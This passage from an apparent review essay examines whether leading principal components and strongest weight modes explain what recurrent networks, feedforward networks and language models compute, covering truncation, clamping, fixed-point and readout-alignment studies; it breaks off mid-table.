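Hawes and Nolan studied a task in which both precision and changed conditions matter. Their agents move along a virtual track 200 units long and earn a reward for stopping between positions 95 and 105. At each step, the agent chooses to stop or go, and a "go" moves it forward at a random speed, which it receives as an input. On half of the trials, a cue shows when the agent is in the reward zone. On the other half, there is no cue, so the agent must work out its position by adding up its past speeds (path integration). Small errors accumulate, so an agent that is slightly wrong at every step can miss the zone.

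They trained 162 models by reinforcement learning, varying the number of units, the nonlinear function and the layers before and after the recurrent network. About half learned the task. The truncation results for the track come from one agent with 512 rectified linear units, which output zero when their summed input is negative.

In this agent, the two strongest singular modes were on average 5.2 times as strong as the mean of the rest. Their output patterns closely matched the first two PCs of the activity, which encoded the agent's position. Hawes and Nolan rebuilt W from only its k strongest modes. At the speeds used in training, the agent could obtain over 75% of the reward with five modes, although it made many unnecessary stops after the reward zone. It needed at least 224 modes, or 44% of the total, to obtain over 99%.

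Unfamiliar speeds were harder for the low-rank agents. With the speeds halved, the intact agent still found the reward, but an agent with 128 modes earned nothing on uncued trials because it either didn't stop or tended to overshoot. With the speeds doubled, low-rank agents stopped too early, and matching the intact agent's first stop took more than 128 modes. Performance fell much less on cued trials, so the agent could still detect the cue and stop, and the damage was mainly to path integration.

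Hawes and Nolan also trained an agent to navigate a two-dimensional maze, where one of five context cues indicates which zone holds the reward. Sixteen modes were enough for the maximum reward on cued trials, and 64 were enough on uncued trials. With only 64 modes, however, the agent took less efficient routes than with all of them, and its activity gave a less accurate estimate of its position. Measuring only the reward would have missed these effects of removing the other modes.

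### How weak modes correct errors

To find out what the weaker modes do, Hawes and Nolan moved the agent at a constant speed and changed the speed for a single step. The activity along the output patterns of modes 1 and 2 then overshot or undershot the value for the agent's true position. In the intact network, this error largely disappeared at the next step. When they cut the network to its two strongest modes just before that step, the error remained, and its size and direction depended on speed and position. Keeping four modes reduced the error somewhat, but matching the intact network's correction required more than 224 modes.

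They conclude that the leading modes track position while many weak modes jointly correct it. The output patterns of different modes are at right angles, so a weak mode can't push the state directly along the output pattern of mode 1. But it can produce activity that overlaps with the *input* pattern of mode 1, and mode 1 responds one step later.

A weak mode can also change which units are silent. Suppose two rectified linear units receive summed inputs of (1, 1), so their total activity is 2. A weak mode that adds (2, −2) changes the inputs to (3, −1) without changing their total. The second unit becomes silent, so the activity is (3, 0) and total activity rises to 3.

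The single-step test could only detect this rectification effect. Hawes and Nolan used the intact network to produce the state before the cut. Mode 1 therefore received the same activity and supplied the same drive along its output pattern with or without the weak modes, so any difference in the result must have come from the nonlinearity.

To test the slower route, they also rewrote W as a table showing how activity along each mode's output pattern affects the drive along that pattern and every other. They then set chosen entries to zero and ran the agent at half speed. The uncued reward fell to zero when they removed the effect of mode 1 or mode 2 on itself, or the effects of the later modes on either of these two. Removing the inputs to a later mode left the reward above 99%.

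This is weaker evidence for correction by weak modes than it may appear. The entry for the effect of mode k on mode 1 equals s₁(v₁ᵀw_k), the strength of mode 1 times the overlap between its input pattern and mode k's output pattern. Setting this entry to zero changes mode 1's input pattern but not mode k. It also stops mode 1 from responding to any speed signal that the input weights deliver along w_k. The experiment shows that mode 1 must respond to activity outside the two leading output patterns, but it doesn't show that weak modes produce that activity.

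### Clamping the activity

Hawes and Nolan also intervened on activity directly. At each time step, they converted the network's activity into its principal components, changed some of the values, and converted the result back into unit activities. They then passed these activities to the output layers and the next recurrent step. Clamping a component to zero holds the activity at its mean along that direction.

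Clamping the first two components to their values for places far from the reward kept the agent from ever stopping, while clamping them to their values for the reward zone or just before it made the agent stop all along the track. These effects show that the leading components help to control behaviour, which correlation alone could not establish.

The leading components were not enough for good performance, however. With only the first four, the network tracked its position but performed worse. It needed 15 components to obtain over 99% of the reward at the training speeds, and more than 35 at new speeds. Component 3, which encodes speed, seemed unimportant until the speeds changed. Component 6 holds only 4.1% of the variance, but clamping it cut performance on uncued trials by 93%. Position could still be decoded almost as well as before, so the network still represented its location but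 no longer used it properly.

An intervention like this can cause failure just by pushing the network into states it never normally visits. Hawes and Nolan checked for this by clamping component 6. They found that the trajectory stayed within its usual region and the units stayed within their usual range of activity. By contrast, increasing all recurrent weights by 10% drove the activity far outside that region. The effects of clamping were similar across 92 successfully trained models.

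They found that size was also a poor guide to influence for single units, as it was for modes and components. They silenced each unit's recurrent output in turn and measured how far the agent's preferred stopping place moved. Altering fewer than 2% of the units, chosen by the size of this effect, predictably shifted where the agent stopped. They had to alter more units when they chose them by their contribution to a leading PC.

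### Does the network need high-rank weights?

The two studies seem to disagree. Krause and colleagues find that most of the weight matrix is unnecessary, while Hawes and Nolan argue that precision and new inputs require high-rank connectivity. The studies differ in the task, the performance they demand and whether they test unfamiliar inputs. They also differ in how they choose what to remove. Hawes and Nolan cite the work on operative dimensions but truncate by singular value, the ordering that Krause and colleagues found misleading. Hawes and Nolan's figure of 224 modes is therefore hard to interpret, since Krause and colleagues also needed most of the singular modes in networks for which 15 operative dimensions were enough.

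Hawes and Nolan's own clamping experiment suggests that the ordering matters a great deal. Let U contain the first 15 components and let μ be the mean activity. With the other components clamped to zero, the recurrent drive becomes

W[μ + UUᵀ(r − μ)] = WUUᵀr + W(I − UUᵀ)μ.

The last term is constant, so the clamped agent has the recurrent dynamics of a network with a fixed extra input and the weight matrix WUUᵀ, which has rank at most 15. This agent still obtained over 99% of the reward at the training speeds. When Hawes and Nolan kept singular modes instead, they needed a rank of at least 224 to reach the same level.

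The weak singular modes may still have contributed, because the matrix WUUᵀ includes a contribution from every mode of W whose input pattern overlaps with the 15 components. Suppose that all 100 modes of a network are equally strong and that its activity lies along a single pattern that overlaps equally with all their input patterns. Deleting half the modes would then remove half the squared length of the recurrent drive, even though a single rank-one matrix could reproduce the full drive exactly. Many weak modes can therefore each be useful even when their combined effect on the activity has only a few dimensions.

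The claim that precise performance at familiar speeds requires high-rank weights looks wrong for this agent. The claim about new speeds is better supported. Even with the more efficient ordering by components, the agent needed more than twice as many dimensions at new speeds as at familiar ones. The number needed at new speeds is only known to be more than 35, so it could be much larger, but if it is close to 35, it is only about 7% of the 512 available.

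A more direct test would apply operative dimensions to the path-integration agents. An experimenter would compute the dimensions from states visited at the training speeds, build reduced matrices of increasing rank, and check whether each matrix keeps 99% of the reward at both the training speeds and new ones. If a few dimensions were enough at both, the apparent need for high rank would come from ordering the modes by strength. If they were enough only at the training speeds, the experimenter could recompute them with states from the new speeds included. If adding a few dimensions then met the criterion, generalisation would depend on particular directions outside the original subspace. If performance still required hundreds of dimensions, Hawes and Nolan would be right that the weights need high rank.

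No one appears to have published this test. The converse test would also be useful. It would run the reduced networks of Krause and colleagues on unfamiliar inputs, with a stricter limit on the increase in error. Their criterion allows the typical error to double, which might hide the kind of small correction that Hawes and Nolan describe.

### Low rank from the start

Removing modes after training shows what one network relies on, but not whether a low-rank network could have learned the task equally well, because the remaining weights can't adapt. In *Leveraging Low-Rank and Sparse Recurrent Connectivity for Robust Closed-Loop Control*, Tumma, Lechner and colleagues (2023) fixed the rank before training. They trained agents to imitate an expert's recorded play in two Atari games, Seaquest and Alien, and in HalfCheetah, a simulated running task. They then let the agents act for themselves,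 so each action affected what the agent saw next.

To test robustness, they altered the agents' visual input in five ways and averaged the rewards. The table gives some of their results for networks with no deleted connections, as a fraction of the expert's reward under the same alterations. It includes standard recurrent networks and closed-form continuous-time networks (CfCs), which use a learned gate to blend the outputs of two recurrent networks.

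| Task | Network | Rank 1 | Rank 5 | Rank 16 | Rank 27 | Full rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Standard | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.51 |
| Alien | Standard | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.58 |
| HalfCheetah | Standard | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.82 |
| Seaquest | CfC | 1.12 | 1.12 | 0.76 | 0.95 | 1.28 |
| Alien | CfC | 0.81 | 1.10 | 0.80 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| HalfCheetah | CfC | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.90 |

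Every low-rank standard network did better than its full-rank counterpart, though the margin in HalfCheetah was small. The evidence is more mixed for the CfCs, which Tumma and colleagues emphasise. Full rank gave the worst CfC score in Alien but the best in Seaquest. The scores also rise and fall irregularly with rank, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Tumma and colleagues explain the benefit of low rank by noting that a disturbance e in the activity changes the recurrent drive by W e, and a low-rank W responds to only a few directions of e. This helps when the disturbance is irrelevant, like noise in an image. But in path integration, an unusual speed is information that the agent has to add up correctly, so a network that filtered it out would get lost. Tumma and colleagues also argue that a short memory helps in their games, whereas path integration needs a long one. The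 two sets of results are therefore compatible, since "robustness to new inputs" means ignoring disturbances in one and using unusual inputs correctly in the other.

Tumma and colleagues also found that the weight change ΔW had a larger norm than the initial weights W0, the opposite of what Schuessler and colleagues found in simpler tasks. They take this as a sign that harder tasks require higher-rank changes, but that doesn't follow, because the norm measures the size of a change, not its rank. The larger norm does suggest that the trained weights of such agents are not mostly left over from their random initialization.

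Low-rank networks can also generalise in tasks where the new input carries information. Beiran, Meirhaeghe and colleagues (2023), in *Parametric control of flexible timing through low-dimensional neural manifolds*, trained networks to produce time intervals of different lengths. Confining the activity to a low-dimensional subspace helped the networks generalise to new intervals when a constant input indicated the context. *Structured flexibility in recurrent neural networks via neuromodulation* compares two kinds of rank-three network on a similar timing task. Networks whose inputs could also modify the recurrent dynamics were more accurate, both on the trained intervals and on longer and shorter ones. Rank alone therefore did not determine how well the networks generalised.

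Restricting activity can even reduce the accumulation of errors. In *Manifold-constrained plasticity enables stable learning in recurrent neural circuits*, a network learned to track a sine wave and then had to continue it using its own output as input. The error grew more slowly when the activity was confined to a fixed low-dimensional subspace than when it could move freely. This experiment constrained the activity rather than the rank of the weights, but it is evidence that precision over long periods does not always need many dimensions. Hawes and Nolan trained only unconstrained networks, so it remains open whether a network restricted to low rank from the start could learn path integration as precisely.

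## Reading a computation from the leading components of activity

Removing weights shows which parts a network needs, but not how the network uses them. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2012) looked for that explanation in the activity. One of their networks had 1,000 units and stored three bits, each set to 1 or −1 by pulses on its own input channel. A table of the network's million recurrent weights doesn't show how this memory works. In a plot of the activity along three principal components, however, the state rests at one of eight points, one for each combination of bits, and a pulse that changes a bit moves the state to another point.

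There is a good case for explaining networks at this level. The eight points and the paths between them are enough to predict how the network will respond to a new sequence of pulses. An account of individual weights would often describe little more than the random matrix that training started from. If two networks have different weights but the same arrangement of resting states and paths, it seems right to say they solve the task in the same way.

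### Finding fixed points and slow points

Sussillo and Barak look for fixed points, states at which the activity doesn't change. With constant input, the network equation has the form τ dx/dt = F(x), where F(x) = −x + W tanh(x) + Bu. They define

q(x) = ½ ‖F(x)‖²,

which is half the squared speed of the state, apart from the factor τ. Since q is zero only at a fixed point, they start from many states that the network visits during the task and adjust each one until q stops falling.

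Running the network would find the attractors but not the saddle points. A saddle attracts activity along some directions and repels it along others, so a state that passes near one soon leaves. Saddles with only one or a few unstable directions are especially useful because they collect activity from a large region and send it towards one attractor or another.

The next step is to linearise the equation around each fixed point x*. A small displacement δ follows

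τ dδ/dt = J δ, with J = −I + W D,

where D is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of tanh for each unit at x*. The eigenvectors of J are patterns of displacement that change independently of one another. A pattern grows if the real part of its eigenvalue is positive and shrinks if it is negative, and an imaginary part makes the state rotate. If every pattern shrinks, the fixed point is an attractor.

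Linearisation can also work where q is small but not zero. A trial lasts a limited time, so a state that drifts very slowly can serve as a memory almost as well as one that never moves. At such a slow point, Sussillo and Barak require the linear term Jδ to be larger than both the remaining speed and the second-order term that linearisation ignores.

### A one-bit memory

The cross-wired network can store one bit. Without input, it has three fixed points, at about (1.9, 1.9), (−1.9, −1.9) and (0, 0). Running the network from (0.5, 0.5) leads to (1.9, 1.9), but minimising q from the same state leads to the origin. This is because the network's speed along the diagonal between the origin and (1.9, 1.9) peaks when both units are at about 0.88, so from (0.5, 0.5) the speed falls towards the origin.

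At the origin, the slope of tanh is 1 and J has an eigenvalue of 1 along the diagonal and −2.8 across it, so the origin is a saddle. At (1.9, 1.9), the slope is only 0.083 and both eigenvalues are negative, so the point is an attractor. States whose two values sum to zero converge to the saddle and form the boundary between the two memories. To switch the memory, an input pulse has to move the state from (−1.9, −1.9) across this boundary. After a weaker pulse, the state returns to where it started.

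| Network | Eigenvalues at (0, 0), along and across the diagonal | Eigenvalues at (1.9, 1.9), along and across | Fixed points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-wired | 1, −2.8 | −0.83, −1.15 | 3 |
| Uniform | 1, −1 | −0.83, −1 | 3 |
| Self-exciting | 1, 1 | −0.83, −0.83 | 9 |

All three two-unit networks behave identically on the diagonal, but the eigenvalues of J differ between them because J contains the weights. In the self-exciting network, the origin repels activity in every direction. Each unit stores its own bit, so four of the nine fixed points are attractors. A search that starts only from states on the diagonal finds three of the nine.

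Sussillo and Barak plot their results along the leading PCs, but they use every unit and every weight to search for fixed points and linearise the dynamics around them. A researcher who had only the plotted trajectories could do neither.

### Fixed points in trained networks

For the three-bit memory, searches from 600 states led to 26 fixed points. Eight were the attractors that store the bits, 16 were saddles with one unstable direction, and two had four unstable directions. To test whether the network uses the saddles, Sussillo and Barak raised the size of a bit-flipping pulse in small steps from 0 to 1. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to a saddle until it crossed over to the other memory. This is better evidence than the plot alone because it links the saddle to the moment when the outcome changes. Not every fixed point seems to matter, since the two with four unstable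 directions had no obvious use and some pairs of memories had more than one saddle between them.

A second network, of 200 units, produced sine waves at 51 frequencies. For each frequency, the activity traced a loop around a fixed point that had two unstable directions and 198 stable ones. The imaginary part of the unstable eigenvalues closely matched the target frequency, even though the activity never came near the fixed point.

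A third network, of 100 units, had to output the average of the last two pulses, so it had to store two continuous values. It stored them on a two-dimensional sheet of slow points. Sussillo and Barak then replaced the network with a linear system that, at each moment, used the linearisation around the nearest of 2,000 slow points. The mean squared difference from the real network was 0.0067 for storing the new pulse, but 0.074 for moving the previous pulse into its new place. The second figure corresponds to a typical error of about 0.27 on values of order 1, so the linear system only roughly approximates that step. When they added random noise to the recurrent weights, the output drifted more but the sheet stayed in roughly the same place, so a description of the activity can remain roughly accurate even after the weights change.

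In context-dependent integration, the slow points form a line, and the position along it stores the running total of the selected signal. A linear network of two units, whose weight matrix has the rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), illustrates how inputs move the state along such a line. Its equations are τ dx₁/dt = x₂ and τ dx₂/dt = −x₂, so every state with x₂ = 0 is a fixed point. A pulse that raises x₂ by 1 is at right angles to this line, but while x₂ decays, x₁ rises by 1 and stays there. A pulse of (1, −1) moves x₁ immediately, but x₁ then returns to its original value. The lasting shift is the dot product of the pulse with (1, 1), which researchers call the selection vector. Although x₁ is the most visible direction of activity here, we can't tell from an input's overlap with x₁ whether the network will store it.

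*Individual variability of neural computations underlying flexible decisions* uses this dot product to describe the possible solutions to such a task. A network can ignore a signal either by turning the selection vector away from it or by changing the pattern in which the signal arrives. In a trained network, a researcher can calculate the selection vector from J and the input pattern from B. Without the weights, the two solutions are much harder to tell apart. Soldado-Magraner, Mante and Sahani (2024), in *Inferring context-dependent computations through linear approximations of prefrontal cortex dynamics*, fitted recordings from monkeys with one model of each solution, and the two models performed equally well.

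### Do different networks share the same structure?

In *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) trained 2,880 networks on each of three tasks: the three-bit flip-flop, sine waves and context-dependent integration. The networks covered every combination of four architectures (one standard and three gated), two nonlinear functions, three sizes and four strengths of weight penalty, with 30 random starting points for each combination.

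They first compared the activity of each pair of networks. They kept the components that hold about 95% of the variance and looked for the linear transformation that best matched one set to the other. By this measure, networks clustered by architecture and by activation function. Some trained tanh networks even resembled untrained networks more than they resembled trained ReLU networks. A good match between leading components is therefore weak evidence that two networks compute in the same way.

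The fixed points were much more similar across architectures. In the flip-flop networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues moved the state slightly away from each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it ended up. The resulting transition probabilities were very similar across architectures. The sine-wave networks had a single fixed point for each frequency, with a weakly unstable oscillation around it. In the integration task, every architecture had an approximate line attractor, though the standard networks integrated with one linear mode and the gated ones spread the integration over many.

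Some of this agreement follows from the tasks. A network that must hold any of eight outputs for an unpredictable time needs eight lasting states, and the boundaries between them will usually contain saddles. Maheswaranathan and colleagues also left out the flip-flop networks that didn't have the most common number of fixed points, although these were fewer than 10%.

Networks trained on the same task can solve it with different dynamics, so *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026), a survey, overstates this work when it concludes that such networks "converge to dynamically equivalent solutions". Qian and Pehlevan trained tanh networks on another one-bit memory task, remembering a stimulus of 1 or −1 for a fixed delay. When they mainly penalised large weights, the networks stored the bit in two stable fixed points. When they penalised activity strongly enough, those fixed points disappeared,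 and the stimulus instead set off a transient that peaked when the output was due. A known delay makes this solution possible. Maheswaranathan and colleagues penalised large weights in every network they trained, so part of the structure their networks shared may come from that penalty.

An untrained network is a useful control here too. *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve* (2026) analyses the Continuous Thought Machine, an image classifier that updates an internal state over many steps. The state follows a moving fixed point, one step behind. Untrained versions of the network also have fixed points that attract the state, so attraction alone is not evidence of learning.

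The choice of starting states also limits which fixed points a search can find. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) describes searches that begin at a network's average activity in each rhythm and at five slightly altered copies of that average. This is a sensible way to find the fixed point nearest to a rhythm, but it can't rule out fixed points further away.

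### When the leading components miss the output

Fixed-point analysis uses the whole network. Many studies stop at the plot, although large readout weights can make a weak component dominate the output. In an extreme case, activity varies independently along two directions, with variances of 99 and 1, and the readout weights are 0 for the first and 10 for the second. The variance of the output is

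0² × 99 + 10² × 1 = 100.

The output comes entirely from the direction that holds 1% of the activity's variance, so a plot of the first PC would miss it despite capturing the other 99%. The same arithmetic applies to signals between brain areas. *Reduced rank regression for neural communication* (2025), a tutorial, compares cases in which the connections align with the strongest components of the sending area's activity, with the weakest, or with neither.

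Schuessler, Mastrogiuseppe and colleagues (2023), in *Aligned and oblique dynamics in recurrent neural networks*, found that trained networks can come close to either extreme. In their cycling task, an initial pulse tells the network whether to rotate its two outputs clockwise or anticlockwise. They trained one network with small readout weights and one with large readout weights, and both learned the task. They then tried to reconstruct the output from the leading PCs:

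| | Small readout weights | Large readout weights |
|---|---|---|
| PCs for 90% of the variance in activity | 4 | 5 |
| R² of the output from two PCs | 0.99 | 0.005 |
| PCs for an R² above 0.9 | 2 | 8 |

An R² of 1 would mean a perfect reconstruction. The first network is called aligned and the second oblique. A dimension count would barely distinguish them, but a plot of the first two PCs would be misleading for the oblique one. In that plot, the activity rotates in the same direction in both conditions, although the outputs rotate in opposite directions. The opposite rotations appear only in components with less variance.

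### Why large readout weights force a low correlation

Schuessler and colleagues read the output from the pre-activations x, so for a single output z with readout weights w,

z = ρ ‖w‖ ‖x‖,

where ‖w‖ and ‖x‖ are the lengths of the two vectors and ρ is the correlation between them. In the two-direction example, ‖w‖ is 10 and the typical sizes of x and z are also 10, so ρ is 0.1. Readout weights of 1 and 0 would give an output of almost the same size with a ρ of 0.995.

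The task fixes the size of the output, z = ρ‖w‖‖x‖, so if ‖x‖ can't change much, a larger ‖w‖ must come with a smaller ρ. Take a network of 512 units with pre-activations of about 1, so that ‖x‖ is about 22.6, and a target output of 1. Schuessler and colleagues used initial readout weights with a length of either 1/√N, which is 0.044 here, or 1. Reaching the target requires a ρ of about 1 with the smaller weights but only 0.044 with the larger ones, which is about the correlation between two random vectors in 512 dimensions.

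The weak point of this argument is the assumption about ‖x‖, because a network could also keep its output small by keeping its activity small. Training without noise does find such solutions. Networks whose initial activity dies away learn a tiny oscillation, and initially chaotic networks learn a tiny correction to their chaos. Neither solution is robust, because noise disrupts the tiny oscillation and chaos amplifies any disturbance. When Schuessler and colleagues added noise during training, the activity had to become larger, and with large readout weights it also had to become less aligned with them. The oblique regime therefore results from large readout weights together with a need for stability.

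They tested this on five tasks: cycling, the three-bit flip-flop, the Mante and Romo tasks, and sine waves of variable frequency. For each task, they trained five networks with small initial readout weights and five with large ones, and training could change every weight. The small readout weights grew somewhat but remained much smaller than the large ones. In every task, the networks with large readout weights had the lower correlation. The difference was weaker in some respects when the recurrent weights started small.

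Standard software initializes readout weights to large values by default, so the leading principal components of a trained network's activity are likely to be a poor guide to its output unless the researcher changes that setting.

### Why oblique networks differ from one another

To see why the leading components of oblique networks vary, split the activity into a large leading part and a small trailing part:

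z = ‖w‖ (ρ_lead ‖x_lead‖ + ρ_trail ‖x_trail‖).

If ‖w‖ is small, only the leading components are large enough to produce the output, so the task determines their shape. If ‖w‖ is large, the trailing components can produce the output alone. The leading components must then have almost no effect on the readout, but their shape is otherwise free, and they can keep features from the random initial weights or from chance events in training.

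The aligned networks trained on the cycling task looked alike apart from a rotation of the axes, whereas the trajectories of the oblique ones visibly differed from one another. Oblique networks were also less similar to one another in the other four tasks. These differences in activity don't necessarily reflect different mechanisms. The oblique flip-flop networks were the least similar, but Schuessler and colleagues saw more noise in them and no obvious qualitative difference. They offer only a rough explanation for the variety, in which training first finds small, fragile solutions that depend on chance, then slowly makes them robust while keeping some of their peculiarities.

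### Influence is not the same as output

A component that contributes nothing to the readout can still be essential. Suppose the two directions with variances of 99 and 1 form an oscillation:

x₁ = 14.1 cos ωt and x₂ = 1.41 sin ωt.

The output is still 10x₂, so it doesn't depend directly on x₁. But x₂ changes at a rate of about 0.1ωx₁, so if an experimenter holds x₁ at zero, x₂ stops changing and so does the output.

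The measured influence of each direction depends on how the pushes are scaled. Pushes of equal size measure how sensitive the network is to each direction. If x₁ and x₂ follow the linear equations of this oscillation, pushing x₁ by 1 changes the output by at most 1, a quarter of a cycle later. Pushing x₂ by 1 changes it by 10, so the weak direction has ten times the influence by this test. To measure how much the network's normal fluctuations matter, each push can instead be one standard deviation of the natural activity, about 10 for x₁ and 1 for x₂. Both pushes then change the output by 10.

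Schuessler and colleagues pushed the activity of their cycling networks by equal amounts along the readout weights and along the first PC. In the oblique network, the push along the readout weights caused a large immediate error in the output, but the network soon recovered. The push along the first PC left a lasting shift in the timing of the oscillation. The leading components of this network's activity therefore sustain the rhythm, even though one can't reconstruct the output from them. In the aligned network, both pushes had lasting effects.

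The oblique network recovers quickly because of negative feedback that it develops during training. Large readout weights amplify any noise that lies along them, so training gradually builds a feedback loop that suppresses this noise. In all five tasks, the activity of oblique networks fluctuated less along the output directions than along random ones. Low variance along a direction can therefore mean that the network controls it tightly. The low-rank suppression in Wan and Rosenbaum's network is similar, and that network's weakest PC lay within 8 degrees of the suppressed direction.

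Qian and Pehlevan give another reason why weak directions can be influential. The sensitivity of a network at each moment is a vector that gives how much the final output changes per unit of push to the activity along each axis. In their linear memory network, the dot product of this vector with the activity stays constant throughout the delay, and it equals 1 for a stimulus of 1. If the activity shrinks to a length of 0.1 during the delay, the sensitivity must have a length of at least 10. A network that keeps its activity small is therefore sensitive to small disturbances, and Qian and Pehlevan found that the most influential directions in such networks were not the ones with the most variance.

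They found the same tendency in nonlinear networks they trained to match one projection of activity from the motor cortex of mice choosing between left and right. As the penalty on activity increased, pushing activity along components outside the main task directions became more likely to reverse the choice.

### Alignment in brain recordings

Schuessler and colleagues also looked for the two regimes in monkeys' motor cortex. The brain's readout weights are usually unknown, so the researchers estimated them by fitting the recorded activity to the animal's movements. They then divided the number of PCs needed to reconstruct the movement by the number needed to explain 90% of the variance in activity.

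| Task | Correlation ρ | PCs for the output ÷ PCs for the activity |
|---|---|---|
| Cycling | 0.04 to 0.07 | 0.7 to 0.8 |
| Reaching to random targets or through a maze | 0.13 | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Moving a cursor through a brain–computer interface | 0.17 to 0.23 | 0.03 to 0.06 in the two largest data sets |

Activity was most aligned in the brain–computer interface task, partly because experimenters typically choose the interface's readout weights to lie among the leading PCs. Alignment was lower in natural movement. An earlier study of the cycling task had found that the leading components of motor cortex activity rotate the same way whether the monkey pedals forwards or backwards, as in the oblique network. However, the correlations are hard to compare across data sets because ρ tends to fall as the number of recorded neurons rises. Schuessler and colleagues see an ordering of the data sets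 rather than two sharply separate regimes.

### When to trust the plot

A plot of leading PCs is a reliable guide to where most of the activity goes, provided that the analyst reports the preprocessing and the share of variance. Any further conclusion needs its own check:

| Conclusion from the plot | Check |
|---|---|
| These components carry the output | Reconstruct the output from them alone |
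| This component drives the behaviour | Push or clamp the activity along it, and along components outside the plot |
| The plotted position determines what happens next | Start from states that differ only outside the plot |
| This saddle or attractor explains the choice | Find its stability in all dimensions, then vary the input until the choice changes |
| Training created this structure | Repeat the analysis on the untrained network |

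If the readout weights are known, the reconstruction should use them, because a fitted decoder can reconstruct the output from activity that the network's readout doesn't use. In the oscillation above, the output almost exactly equals x₁ a quarter of a cycle earlier, so a decoder that allows a delay would reconstruct the output from x₁, even though x₁ has a readout weight of zero. Delays are sometimes justified, as when a hand moves 100 milliseconds after the activity in motor cortex, but they weaken the conclusion.

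A good reconstruction also doesn't show that the other components are unnecessary. They may correct errors or matter only for unfamiliar inputs, as Hawes and Nolan found when they clamped minor components in their path-integration agents. Perturbing the activity is the only direct test, and the perturbed states should stay within the network's normal range.

The check on saddles and attractors is the hardest to carry out in a brain, because the researcher must first fit the equations to the recordings. A fitted model can contain attractors that the real circuit lacks.

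## Variance and importance in feedforward networks and language models

Oblique recurrent networks carry their output in components with little variance. Recurrence could explain this, because feedback lets a network amplify some directions and suppress others over many time steps. A signal passes through each layer of a feedforward network only once, so if variance is a poor guide to function there too, recurrence can't be the whole explanation.

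### Two features that matter equally

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) trained four-layer feedforward networks on lists of 32 binary inputs. Each network had two outputs, one for an easy feature (the value of a single input) and one for a hard feature (whether the sum of four other inputs was odd). The remaining 27 inputs were noise. The networks learned both features perfectly, even for lists they had not seen in training.

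Both outputs are simple readouts of the last hidden layer, so the two features have the same role there. To measure how strongly the layer represents a feature, Lampinen and colleagues used linear regression to predict the layer's activity from the feature's value, and took the share of variance explained. *Representation biases*, a later paper by Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025), reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one only about 5%. The variance explained by the easy feature kept growing long after the network had mastered it, especially while the network was learning the hard one.

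If a feature is present in half the inputs and shifts the activity by a vector d, it contributes a variance of ‖d‖²/4. A tenfold gap in variance therefore means that the easy feature's shift is about 3.2 times as long as the hard one's. Readout weights 3.2 times as large along the hard direction would make up the difference.

These directions control the outputs. Adding multiples of a feature's shift to the activity could flip every answer about that feature without changing any answer about the other feature, unless the added vector was extremely large. Flipping the answers about the hard feature took a smaller vector, as expected from its shorter shift.

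Some of the gap comes from the order of learning, since networks normally learn the easy feature first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature before adding the easy one, the gap narrowed but did not close. The rest comes from how a network can encode a nonlinear feature. For example, a network might decide whether a sum is odd by first counting the active inputs. Its activity would then vary with the count, and a regression on "odd" or "even" would miss much of that variation. The researchers therefore repeated the regression with a separate label for each of the 16 patterns of the four inputs. The gap disappeared for networks that had learned the hard feature first, but a large gap remained for networks that had learned both features at once.

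A feature's simplicity doesn't always determine how much variance it takes up. Rare features took up less variance than common ones of equal difficulty, and in transformers that gave several answers in sequence, earlier answers generally took up more than later ones. In networks trained with Adam and moderate dropout, which randomly silences units during training, the hard feature ended up with slightly more variance than the easy one. ResNets, which are image networks with shortcuts between layers, represented the shape of a single object more strongly than its colour even though they learned colour first.

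In the original experiment, the first two principal components separate the inputs by the easy feature alone. With only those two, the network's accuracy is still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one, and it takes at least four components to exceed chance. Adding more easy features to the task moves the hard one into even later components.

Comparisons between networks can mislead in the same way. Representational similarity analysis tests whether pairs of inputs that evoke similar activity in one network also do so in another. By this measure, two networks that both computed hard features appeared less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only easy features.

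### Two dimensions out of 768

Language models are harder to analyze because nobody has a list of the features they compute. Most are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each one, called the residual stream. Each block of the model adds to this vector in two steps. Attention brings in information from other tokens, and a small feedforward network, or MLP, then processes each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the final vector.

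In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that two of the residual stream's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after block 3 of GPT-2, a small model from 2019. Salfati then projected the activity in blocks 3 to 8 onto its leading components and measured the model's perplexity. A perplexity of 47 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 47 equally likely tokens.

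| Dimensions kept | Share of variance | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | about 95% | 3,441 |
| 64 | about 99% | 524 |
| 256 | about 99.9% | 145 |
| 768 | 100% | 47 |

Salfati works at a compression company and used only 16 samples of held-out text, but these increases are far too large to be sampling noise. The explanation is less convincing. Salfati defines a direction's importance as its variance times the model's sensitivity to it, finds that sensitivity is roughly uniform, and concludes that importance is spread broadly. But if sensitivity is uniform, importance is as concentrated as variance.

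In Mistral 7B, the 128 directions with the most variance in a middle block had a 4% overlap with the 128 that best predicted the final block's output. This is close to chance, since two random 128-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional space overlap by about 3% on average, if overlap means the mean squared cosine. High-variance directions therefore seem no less predictive than random ones.

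### How a few tokens create most of the variance

In many models, a few tokens have enormous activations. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) traces them to one layer, whose feedforward part amplifies the first token to hundreds or thousands of times the level of the others. Because variance depends on squared distance, such a token can account for most of the variance. If 1 token in 100 lies 50 units from the others along one direction, and the ordinary tokens have a total variance of 1, the rare token adds 0.01 × 0.99 × 50², or about 25, so that single direction holds 96% of the variance.

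In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) checked how much this matters in real models. They measured the first component's share of the variance with and without the first token of each text. They also replaced this component at a middle layer, first with its overall mean and then with its mean for each position in the text. Loss here is the natural logarithm of perplexity, so a rise of 0.8 multiplies perplexity by about 2.2.

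| Model | PC1 share, all tokens | PC1 share, no first token | Normal loss | Loss with PC1 at its overall mean | Loss with PC1 at its mean for each position |
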